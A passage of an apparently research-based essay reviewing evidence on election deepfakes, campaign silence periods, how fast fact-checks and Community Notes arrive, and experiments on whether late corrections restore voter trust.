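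| Macri video, 2025 | Less than a day | Unclear, but the victims did | 22:14 that evening | 500,000 or 14 million views | Lospennato came third |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | About a day and a half | Everyone | The next day | 5,000 to 25,000 calls | Biden won |
| Georgia voting video, 2024 | Five days | Everyone | The same evening | No firm count | Trump won Georgia |

In each case, as in Slovakia, someone with authority responded within about a day, whatever the law allowed. So there is no sign in these cases that a silence period delays the first denial. If it does harm, it is probably by limiting who repeats the denial afterwards. The table has no figures for this because nobody counted how many people each denial reached.

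The speed of the response seems to have depended more on whether somebody held a record that contradicted the fake. The Buenos Aires tribunal had the list of candidates, and Formella knew the voting rules. The fact-checkers in Slovakia took longer because they had only the audio to examine. A fabricated private conversation is therefore harder to rebut quickly than a fabricated official act.

Hungary had dropped its general campaign silence years before its 2026 election, and much of the campaign's AI-made material appeared months before the vote on 12 April. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a video that Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, posted on 28 October 2025. It showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, speaking about pension cuts in words that came from other people associated with his party. The video drew 500,000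 views. Magyar announced a criminal complaint and had more than five months to answer the video before the vote.

Having a long time to respond does not guarantee a quick correction. On 13 October 2025 the parliamentary group of the governing party, Fidesz, posted an altered video in which Magyar seemed to smash a cardboard figure of the prime minister. AFP's Hungarian fact-checkers published their article about it five weeks later, on 17 November. Others may well have exposed it sooner. But AFP had checked the Slovak recording within a day, so an approaching election may push people to respond faster.

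The Hungarian campaigners could also repeat a theme and pay to spread it, which a forger who waits until the last day cannot easily do. One government-aligned group's video was played 28 million times in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. Another had 17 million views, while Meta's advertising records showed that it reached at least 1.9 million different users. The gap between views and users is a good reason to distrust estimates of voters reached that are based on view counts, including those for Buenos Aires.

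Surveys can partly help with that problem. In a telephone poll of 1,000 Hungarians in late March, 73 per cent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had made or altered. Of those, 37 per cent had at some time thought such a video was real and later learned the truth. But 88 per cent of Magyar's supporters reported seeing such videos, compared with 53 per cent of Fidesz's. Magyar's supporters may have seen more of them, or been readier to recognise a fake that attacked their own side. The poll also could not measure how many people still believed a fake video.

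### Why famous cases mislead

The whole table has the same problem, because a fabrication is recorded only after somebody has noticed it, shown that it is false and told others. Fakes that nobody exposed before the vote are missing, so the response times above are probably shorter than typical. Fakes that had no effect are mostly missing too, which makes late forgeries look more effective than they are.

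Some cases are famous because their makers wanted attention. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the Biden robocall, said he did it to warn people about AI. Other cases are famous because the election result was close or surprising, which makes the result poor evidence of the fake's effect.

Some later accounts of these cases contain errors. Lawand uses the Macri video to illustrate a "temporal asymmetry" between fast fakes and slow remedies, and writes that the case took days to resolve. The tribunal took less than four hours to order the posts removed, though any later proceedings took longer. Demény and colleagues repeat the mistaken claim that Slovakia's silence period kept parties and the media from answering the forged recording.

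No important deepfake appeared before the US presidential election of 2020, although politicians and security experts had repeatedly warned that one might be released two or three days before the vote. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, offers four reasons: stricter policies on social networks, new laws in states such as California, the cost and difficulty of making a good deepfake, and greater public awareness. He also quotes commentators who thought that selective editing and plain lies already worked well enough.

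All four conditions held at once, so a single election cannot show which of them mattered, and Meneses warns against expecting the same result elsewhere. The third condition has since weakened badly. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) describes websites where anyone could make a deepfake for free in less than 30 seconds.

Meneses also mentions a little-remembered late deepfake case. The day before Delhi's election in February 2020, during India's silence period, two videos appeared in which Manoj Tiwari, a local party leader, urged people to vote for his party. The press later reported that the videos were deepfakes. Because they promoted Tiwari, there was no obvious victim to denounce them.

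A fairer comparison would start with elections chosen in advance, some with a silence period and some without, instead of a list of fakes. Researchers would record every fabrication they could find from the last week of each campaign, including those that only a few hundred people saw, and count how many people each denial reached. They would still miss the forgeries that nobody recognised, but they could at least compare how many people corrections reach with and without a silence period.

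## How fast falsehoods spread and corrections arrive

A newspaper called the Slovak recording a hoax within four hours, and AFP published its check within ten. That was unusually fast. Estimates of the typical delay range from several hours to four days, partly because researchers use different start and end points to measure it.

### From a rumour to a fact-check

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, compared about 1.3 million tweets that linked to fake news sites with about 155,000 that linked to fact-checking sites. The two volumes rose and fell together most closely with fact-checking tweets trailing by 13 hours. This lag is between total volumes, so it doesn't show how long any particular story went unanswered. It also reflects when people shared fact-checks, which may be well after the fact-checks were published.

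In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016), Zubiaga and colleagues measured the time from the first tweet about each rumour to the tweet that settled it. True rumours typically took about two hours and false ones more than 14. A likely reason is that one photograph or official statement can confirm that something happened, while it takes longer to show that it didn't.

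In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They did not measure correction. Their sample included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so it omits falsehoods that nobody noticed and true stories too dull to check.

Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, took 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections, which other researchers had collected as they appeared, and searched Google for fact-checks of each. They found fact-checks for only 63. Among those, the median time from the first Twitter post to the first published fact-check was four days, by which point users had already made 79 per cent of the posts about the rumour.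 If such a rumour had started at the beginning of Slovakia's 70-hour silence period, the typical fact-check would have come out after the polls closed.

Fact-checkers were also less likely to examine rumours that began before election day, the ones most relevant to silence periods. They checked 37 per cent of these, compared with 58 per cent of rumours that began afterwards. They checked all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of 32 about people being prevented from voting, perhaps because first-hand accounts are harder to disprove. How fast a rumour spread made little difference to whether it was checked.

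### How a note gets onto a post

Community Notes, the correction system on X, should be faster because it doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers. A volunteer writes a short note about a post, and other volunteers rate it. If an algorithm finds that people who usually disagree consider the note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) uses the main scoring formula to show that waiting for ratings causes much of the delay. A note's score must reach 0.40. With *k* ratings, the score is roughly *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9), where *r* measures how much better the ratings are than expected from those raters, given their usual generosity and viewpoint. The 9 has the same effect as nine extra ratings of zero. With ten ratings, *r* must be at least 0.76, but with 50 it need only be 0.47. A good note can therefore remain hidden simply because few people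 have rated it. Once a note qualifies, processing and a deliberate hold add about an hour.

The formula makes it harder for a few allies to push a bad note onto a post. A forger can also exploit it, because ratings can suppress a note as well as promote it. In Laprevotte's simulated attacks, one established account could suppress 24 per cent of the notes it targeted under X's current rules. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that even a displayed note can disappear if later ratings are unfavourable. An attacker who wants to influence an election only needs to keep a note off a post until the polls close.

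### How long notes take, and how many appear

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean was higher, at 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. The timing data cover January 2023 to May 2025.

Two other papers give separate times for writing and rating notes on health posts. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until somebody wrote the first note and 7.2 more until raters reached a verdict on it, favourable or not. In *Better with Experience* (2026), the first note took between 6.1 and 7.1 hours, depending on whether the post contained images or video, and the verdict took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours.

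| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | People share fake news links | People share fact-check links | About 13 hours |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | First tweet of a false rumour | A tweet settles it | Over 14 hours |
| Wack and colleagues | First post of a rumour | First fact-check published | 4 days |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post | First helpful note | 15.3 hours |
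| *Beyond the Crowd* | Health post | First note written | 10.4 hours |
| *Better with Experience* | Health post | First note written | 6.1 to 7.1 hours |

Most notes are never published. By Laprevotte's count, X published 91,670 (11 per cent) of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta, which uses a similar system, published only 6 per cent. Some of the unpublished notes were not worth publishing. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that contributors often use notes to argue, and that someone had objected that no note was needed on about 68 per cent of the posts with notes.

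Nobody knows what share of misleading posts gets a note, because that would require a count of misleading posts. The nearest figure, from De and colleagues (cited by Laprevotte), is that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one.

### What a note does once it appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how notes affect sharing, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 displayed a note. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, a post gained 46 per cent fewer reposts and 13.5 per cent fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 and 5.5 per cent, because so much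 of the spread came before the note.

Dividing one reduction by the other gives the share of reposts or views that a note came early enough to affect. By this calculation, about three quarters of reposts and three fifths of views came before the typical note. The last column below shows the same calculation for faster and slower notes.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Share of reposts before the note |
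| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

A very late note may bring a forgotten post new attention. Posts with the slowest notes gained 13.6 per cent more views after the note than the comparison predicted, but fewer likes and reposts. Reposts tended to fall more when the note's writer had flagged altered media, which is encouraging for countering deepfakes. These patterns could have other causes, since posts with fast notes differ in other ways from posts with slow ones.

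### Whether AI writers have cut the delay

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent over the following year. They work on Community Notes at X's parent company and built the largest of these AI systems, the Community Writer, which produced 52 per cent of all helpful notes in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60 per cent of the time.

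AI systems can draft a note in minutes, but they must first find the post on one of the lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from questions to its chatbot, such as "@grok is this true?" The median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list and ten hours old when it reached the smallest. A tenth of the posts on the largest list arrived within nine minutes of publication, so a forgery that alarmed many people at once might get there quickly.

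Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, and there are too few volunteers. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of proposed notes grew by 59 per cent while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). In the field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the AI notes that earned helpful status took a median of 7.4 hours to do so, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. That difference could be due to chance, and the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they arrived later and received fewer ratings.

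The health figures are consistent with this. The wait for a first note fell by several hours between the two papers, but the wait for a verdict hardly changed. The papers used different samples, so AI may not explain the shorter wait for a first note. AI writers have clearly increased the number of notes, but there is little evidence that readers see them much sooner.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of at least five notes that X has already published, subject to some safeguards. In a replay of X's own data, this rule added 35,945 notes, but the notes that X also published appeared only 0.9 hours sooner at the median. The rule made notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. Five colluding accounts promoted 17.7 per cent of their targets, up from 4.0 per cent under the current rules. Under the proposed rule, a forger's allies might attach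 a false "correction" to a genuine recording.

A silence period could also slow notes down, even though nobody has forbidden volunteers to write them. The Community Writer may decline to write a note if it can't find adequate sources, and human writers also rely on published material. For a forged private conversation, the first source is likely to be the victim's denial or a news report. If the silence delays both, volunteers have little to cite.

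### How much of the audience has already gone

How much these delays matter depends on how quickly people see a post. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over 11 hours and again after 24 hours. The median tweet received half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Castillo, El-Haddad and colleagues (2013), in *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions*, found that visits to news articles had longer half-lives, averaging 8 hours for one type of article and 20 hours for another.

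If the rate of new views halves over each half-life *h*, the share of all views that has occurred by time *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). Many tweets gain views quickly at first and then fade more slowly than this, along what Pfeffer and colleagues describe as a logarithmic curve. The second row of the table uses that curve and counts only the first day's views, so it reaches 100 per cent at 24 hours by definition.

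| How views arrive | Over before a correction at 3 hours | At 10 hours | At 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half within 80 minutes, steady fading | 79% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Half within 80 minutes, slower fading | 64% | 85% | 100% |
| Half within 8 hours, steady fading | 23% | 58% | 88% |
| Half within 20 hours, steady fading | 10% | 29% | 56% |

Britain's planned system should alert candidates to a deepfake within three hours, and AFP needed about ten hours to respond in Slovakia. Both responses would come too late to reach most viewers of an ordinary tweet as they watch.

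A forgery that worries a campaign may spread for longer than an ordinary tweet, however. In another sample, Pfeffer and colleagues found that the median tweet had seven views after half an hour, and successful posts can keep spreading for days. Slaughter and colleagues' results suggest something closer to the 8-hour row, since posts that got a note within 12 hours had received only about half of their reposts by then. But that sample favours long-lived posts, because a post that people stop seeing is unlikely to collect enough ratings for a note. Video may last longer still. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) measures the half-life of YouTube videos in days and notes that most still gain views after four months.

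The choice of row matters for the argument about silence periods. If a fake spreads slowly, a note or label on the post can protect many of the people who have yet to see it, whatever broadcasters are allowed to say. If it spreads within an hour or two, nearly everyone who will see it already has, and a correction has to reach them some other way. News programmes are one of the main ways to reach them, and a silence period may restrict those programmes.

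### How many votes are still open

A late correction can still matter if the people who saw the fake haven't voted. Nearly 30 per cent of the Irish referendum voters decided in the last two days, but exit polls suggested that fewer than one American voter in ten decided in the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Referendums on unfamiliar questions leave more people undecided than contests between two famous candidates.

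Many Americans also vote before election day. The University of Florida's Election Lab counted about 88 million early and postal ballots in 2024, out of roughly 155 million votes. In Germany's federal election of February 2025, 37 per cent of voters voted by post.

Suppose 100,000 people see a forged clip on the day before the polls open, and a correction appears after ten hours. On the slower-fading curve for tweets, 85,000 of them have seen it by then. If they resemble the Irish referendum voters, about 25,000 were still making up their minds. If they resemble American voters in 2024, only about 37,000 had yet to vote, and fewer than 8,500 were late deciders. Counting each view as a separate voter probably makes these numbers too high. They also leave out decided voters whom the clip might persuade to switch or stay at home.

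Early voting reduces the effect of a silence period, because nothing said or suppressed in the last two days of the campaign can change a vote already cast. Somebody who votes a week early does so while candidates and broadcasters can still answer a forgery. But a forger who knows that half the electorate will vote early might release a fake just before early voting begins, when no silence rule applies, and reach many people who will vote before the fact-check is ready.

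### Whether the people who saw the fake see the correction

A published correction may not reach the people who need it. Wack and colleagues counted 12,510 posts that linked to a fact-check of one of the midterm rumours, about 1.2 per cent of the more than one million posts about those rumours. Left-leaning users shared most of these fact-checks, including 80 per cent of those about right-leaning rumours, which mainly right-leaning users had spread. The count leaves out denials posted without a link, so it understates how much correction took place.

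Wack and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 US election in which fewer than 3 per cent of people who had seen an article containing misinformation also read the fact-check of it. The 60 per cent reached by corrections in the invented example at the start therefore looks very optimistic for fact-checking articles alone. Corrections also reach people through television coverage, a candidate's own posts and conversations with friends, but nobody has measured how many more.

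Most of these figures come from X, where researchers could collect public posts or use data the company publishes. They are weak evidence of how falsehoods and corrections spread through the private messages and chain emails that carried the Slovak recording, or through radio and television. Corrections could reach a family chat group later, because strangers can't see the clip, or sooner, because a sceptical relative objects at once.

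### Asking a chatbot about a clip

A voter who sees a suspicious clip on the eve of an election may ask a chatbot about it rather than wait for a fact-checker. Before the 2026 midterms, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested how well that works. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes two quite different results.

The researchers first tested six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and similar subjects. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims, though some made small mistakes. Claude, for instance, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

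Recognising fabricated evidence was much harder for the chatbots. The researchers used AI tools to make convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. They had the same weakness with audio and video.

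Claims about voting machines have circulated for years, so chatbots can draw on many published rebuttals, but there are none for a new recording. If a forgery is released during a silence period, a chatbot will therefore probably be least useful in the hours before anyone publishes a denial.

Since August 2026, California has required large AI providers to offer free detection tools and to put what the California State Assembly calls "latent disclosures" in their output, which mark it as AI-made. Software can detect these labels even when people can't see them. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found in October that most chatbots didn't look for the labels, so voters who relied on a chatbot gained little from them.

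That should be fairly easy to fix, but a label can identify only fakes made with tools that add one, and only if nobody has removed it. When a chatbot finds no label on a recording of a candidate, the voter still can't tell whether someone forged it or recorded it on a phone.

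## What experiments show about corrections, timing and votes

A fact-check has a more lasting benefit when people see it just after reading a headline than just before. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media, half true and half false, and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, some alongside it, and some after they had read and rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

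Tags shown after headlines cut the number that people misjudged a week later by 25.3 per cent, while tags shown alongside them cut it by 8.6 per cent. Tags shown beforehand made little difference, raising errors by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and cutting them by 5.7 per cent in another.

These percentages cover both true and false headlines, but only the false ones resemble a forgery. On a four-point scale, tags lowered belief in false headlines by 0.12 points when shown afterwards and by 0.08 when shown alongside, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage of showing tags afterwards came from people becoming more willing to believe true headlines.

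The "after" tags also appeared immediately after the headlines, so the experiment doesn't show that a denial works as well the next day. Brashier and colleagues think the late tags worked as feedback, because people remember an answer better after committing to a guess. Someone scrolling through a phone may not have made a guess, so a late correction may help them less.

### The order of claim and correction

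Other experiments have also found that corrections work better when they come after the false claim. Dai, Yu and Shen (2021), in *The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction*, gave 271 Americans an article about a road accident that contained both a mistaken explanation and the true one. When asked what had happened, readers scored 2.29 out of 3 if they had read the mistaken explanation first and 1.77 if they had read the true one first. Explaining how the mistake had arisen raised scores from 1.84 to 2.21. Both effects lasted at least a week.

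For a forged recording, the equivalent explanation would be how and why somebody made it. Fact-checkers can seldom establish that within hours, and in Slovakia nobody has publicly established it.

Gunasekara, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Timing Matters*, tested short videos, which are closer to what voters see on their phones. They paired false videos with correction videos and assigned 120 people to see the correction before, during or after the falsehood. Corrections reduced belief at all three points, but worked best after the falsehood and worst during it. In the headline experiment, by contrast, a tag shown alongside the headline worked slightly better than one shown beforehand. This may be because a correction in the middle of a video interrupts it, while a tag beside a headline does not.

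Other forms of prebunking may work even though advance tags did poorly. An advance tag labels a headline true or false before people read it, whereas other forms give people knowledge they can use later. Scientific American reported on experiments in the United States and Brazil in which explaining how officials secure elections made people less receptive to later claims of fraud. Election officials can prepare such explanations because fraud claims are predictable. A candidate can warn voters to expect a forgery, as Macron did in 2017, but can't rebut a fabricated conversation before it exists.

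### Corrections that arrive a day or two later

In *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, Rich and Zaragoza (2020) had people read a news story containing a mistake and then receive the correction either minutes or two days later. They found no evidence that the longer delay made the correction less effective. In 2022, Miller, Wissman and Peterson also compared delays of ten minutes and two days and found no significant overall difference.

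Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, did find that delay made corrections less effective, but mainly after a week. She divided 86 Chinese students into groups that received corrections immediately, after a day or after a week. When the correction offered another explanation of events, students who had waited a week relied more on the original misinformation in their reasoning than the other two groups. A one-day delay made no significant difference. When the correction came from an authoritative source, waiting a week was worse than waiting a day, but not significantly worse than an immediate correction.

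Jia interprets her results as disagreeing with the earlier ones, but the studies overlap only at short delays, where their findings are compatible. Each of her groups had only 25 to 31 students, so a comparison between two of them would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. Every group received a correction, so her data can't show how much even the fastest correction helped.

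If a delay of up to two days barely weakens a correction, most of the harm from slow fact-checking must come from people never seeing the fact-check or voting before they do. A correction's reach would then matter more than its speed, and a broadcast silence restricts reach. This inference needs some caution because everyone in these experiments was certain to receive the correction, and nobody spent the two days discussing the false story with friends or watching it again.

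### Whether a deepfake persuades more than text

Experiments disagree about whether forged video does more damage than a written lie. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) used a professional actor to make deepfakes of invented scandals, and found them about as believable as the same false stories in text or audio. Over 40 per cent of people were deceived, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The deepfakes also lowered opinions of their target about as much as other fake news or a negative campaign advertisement did.

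*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports a similar result from an Irish experiment with 443 people. Homemade deepfakes gave some viewers false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut stated voting intention by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a different conclusion with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for him or her, but text-only fakes did not. Even in this experiment, the most favourable to the idea that video is special, it made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or made with ordinary editing.

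A clip's influence on viewers also does not depend only on how credible they find it. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post was genuine, and the other three used a false caption, simple editing or a deepfake to suggest that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Viewers found the deepfake the least credible, yet they were more likely than viewers of the genuine post to think she favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47 on a seven-point scale), and they rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The simple edit changed beliefs about her views at least as much as the deepfake did. The false caption was more credible than the deepfake but had no significant effect on either measure.

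Weikmann and colleagues made their deepfake with a phone app and a voice imitator, and fakes have improved since. In a Utah Valley University experiment reported by TechBuzz News (2026), 632 people said how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, watched a real or deepfake video arguing for one side, and then answered again. The two kinds of video changed opinions to a similar extent. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real, while only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as real. These videos made arguments, though, and an argument can be sound whoever delivers it, whereas a forged confession has no value as evidence once people know it is forged.

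### Clips that people know are fake

Some people rely on a forged confession even when they know it is forged. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a secretly filmed conversation in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real video of an actor and others saw a deepfake. Before watching, they received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a warning that this video had been identified as a deepfake. In another experiment, British participants saw a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

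The table gives the share of people in each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In a control group that watched the bribe video with the incriminating words obscured, the figure was 10.4 per cent. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Many of the people still influenced had noticed and believed the warning. In an earlier experiment with the same deepfake, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that it was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

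But participants knew nothing else about Carter. Some may have treated the whole thing as a story and guessed that its author meant him to be guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. Voters know much more about a real candidate, which could make them quicker to discard a fake, or slower if the fake fits what they already suspect.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, confirmed the basic finding in two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Their deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than did people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had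 convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the effect the video had with no warning and a respectable witness.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction can leave part of a story unexplained. If the politician wasn't driving, people still don't know who was, and they may keep using the false answer because they have no other. A forged recording about vote-rigging doesn't leave this gap, since without the recording there is no crime to explain. A denial might therefore work better against the Slovak clip than it did against the hit-and-run video, though nobody has tested this.

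Both teams also put their warnings before the video, where Brashier's tags did least good. A denial heard afterwards may do better.

General warnings can also make people discount real evidence. In the bribe experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist didn't make them more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it made them less likely to think Carter was guilty, including when the video was real. The police warning in Slovakia didn't identify which recording to ignore, and it might similarly have made voters a little more doubtful of every recording.

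### From belief to votes

Several experiments have found that fact-checks correct people's beliefs without changing their support for a candidate. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues gave people fact-checks of misleading claims that Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. Oscar Barrera and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,480 French voters in 2017, using misleading statements by Marine Le Pen about refugees. Her statements won her support, and official figures improved voters' knowledge but didn't reduce that support.

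These results bear only indirectly on forgeries, although commentators sometimes cite them as evidence that corrections are useless in elections. Trump and Le Pen had made the false claims themselves, so the experiments measured whether voters punish a politician for being wrong. A voter may like Le Pen's position on immigration and not mind that her figures were wrong. The victim of a forgery has said nothing false, and a correction removes the only reason the forgery gave voters to turn against the victim.

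Two experiments that come closer to the victim's situation had conflicting results. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage from fake scandal videos and sometimes eliminated it. She measured voting intentions as well as attitudes. Michael Hameleers and colleagues found that fact-checks made people less likely to believe a deepfake but did not repair the politician's reputation, according to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. They ran their experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed the Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants.

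The content of the fact-checks may explain part of the disagreement. Petrova describes the ones in Hameleers's experiment as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Such a fact-check can refute what the fake Pelosi said about the riot without telling viewers that Pelosi never said it. The videos were also so out of character that most viewers already doubted them, which left less for a fact-check to correct. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, whose votes a candidate most needs to keep.

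A thorough correction can probably undo most of the harm, but few voters will get a clear explanation from the person who made the fake, as participants in the Irish experiment did. The researchers told participants exactly what was fake, then tested 300 people in a follow-up and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that between 86 and 92 per cent of them could identify the fake story.

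### How quickly the effects fade

The best reason to expect a late forgery to do more harm is that persuasion wears off. In Hameleers's experiment, participants answered questions at the start, after two days and after five days. By the last survey, the damage to both politicians had largely faded, though it had been greater among Americans who saw the deepfake twice. A forgery released a week before the vote might therefore lose its effect without being corrected, while one released two days before would still have much of its effect.

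The effect of campaign advertising fades at a similar pace. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to randomise where and when about $2 million of television and radio advertising ran. The television advertisements raised his support sharply, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

Corrections fade as well. Rich and Zaragoza found that people drifted back towards the original mistake in the two days after a correction, even though they still remembered the correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* compared how much the false claim and the correction affected people's answers. In immediate tests, the false claim accounted for 43 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, and the correction for 49 per cent. After a delay, these figures were 15 and 7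 per cent, so the correction had lost more of its effect than the false claim had. *You don't have to tell a story!* attributes the weakening of corrections to ordinary forgetting.

In two experiments with a total of 6,983 people, Chae, Groeling and Song (2025) found that the benefit of fact-checks had mostly disappeared within two weeks (*Time is the fire in which message effects burn*). Simple reminders about accuracy made the benefit last longer. This may be because people still know the truth but no longer have it in mind, as *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) suggests. A candidate who issued a denial on Thursday would therefore do well to repeat it on Friday, but a silence period may forbid this.

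An invented example shows how fading changes the value of a reply. Suppose a forgery lowers a candidate's support by 10 percentage points among the people who see it, and the loss halves every two days. The loss remaining on election day is 0.9 points if they see it a week before the vote and 5 points if they see it two days before. A correction that reaches all of them and halves the remaining loss would recover about 0.4 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. In this example, late release does more damage even when everyone is free to reply, but a reply also recovers about six times as much support.

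Late persuasion may be harder than this suggests. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Early contact sometimes changed opinions, but the change faded before the vote, and contact close to election day usually had little immediate effect. By then most voters had a party and a candidate. A forged scandal is more startling than a leaflet, so it might still sway some of them. Primaries and referendums are probably more vulnerable, because voters can't rely on party loyalty to decide.

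### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have directly tested the objection to silence periods. Such a test would need a false claim, a fixed voting deadline and random assignment of whether the target may answer.

Dan's experiment comes closest to this case, since she randomised a fact-check and measured voting intentions, but the fact-check came from a journalist instead of the victim, and there was no deadline. Researchers have randomised politicians' own replies to study the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from falsely calling genuine evidence fake. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno report that such denials can win back support after a real scandal, though they were less believable when the evidence was a video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual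 Material*, found that dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake may also succeed. Voters evidently listen to politicians' denials, even false ones.

An experiment could use a fictional election lasting a week. Participants would follow it through a news feed, choosing what to open, and vote at a set time. They would receive a small payment that depended on the winner's policies. Researchers would release a forged recording either a week or a day before the vote, and in each case randomly allow or forbid replies from the candidate and reports by news outlets. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of lateness from the effect of the silence. Because the early and late groups would see the same recording, the experiment would also test the prediction by Gratton and colleagues that voters discount late claims.

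Half the participants should know about the silence rule. People who don't know about it may take a candidate's silence as an admission, while those who do may suspend judgement. If the difference is large, a government could reduce the harm by reminding voters that candidates are not free to answer.

Some groups should also receive an authentic recording, to show how many votes a guilty candidate could win back with a false denial.

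The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of the two groups compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference in an evenly divided vote. Brashier and colleagues recruited fewer than 4,400 people for all their groups combined.

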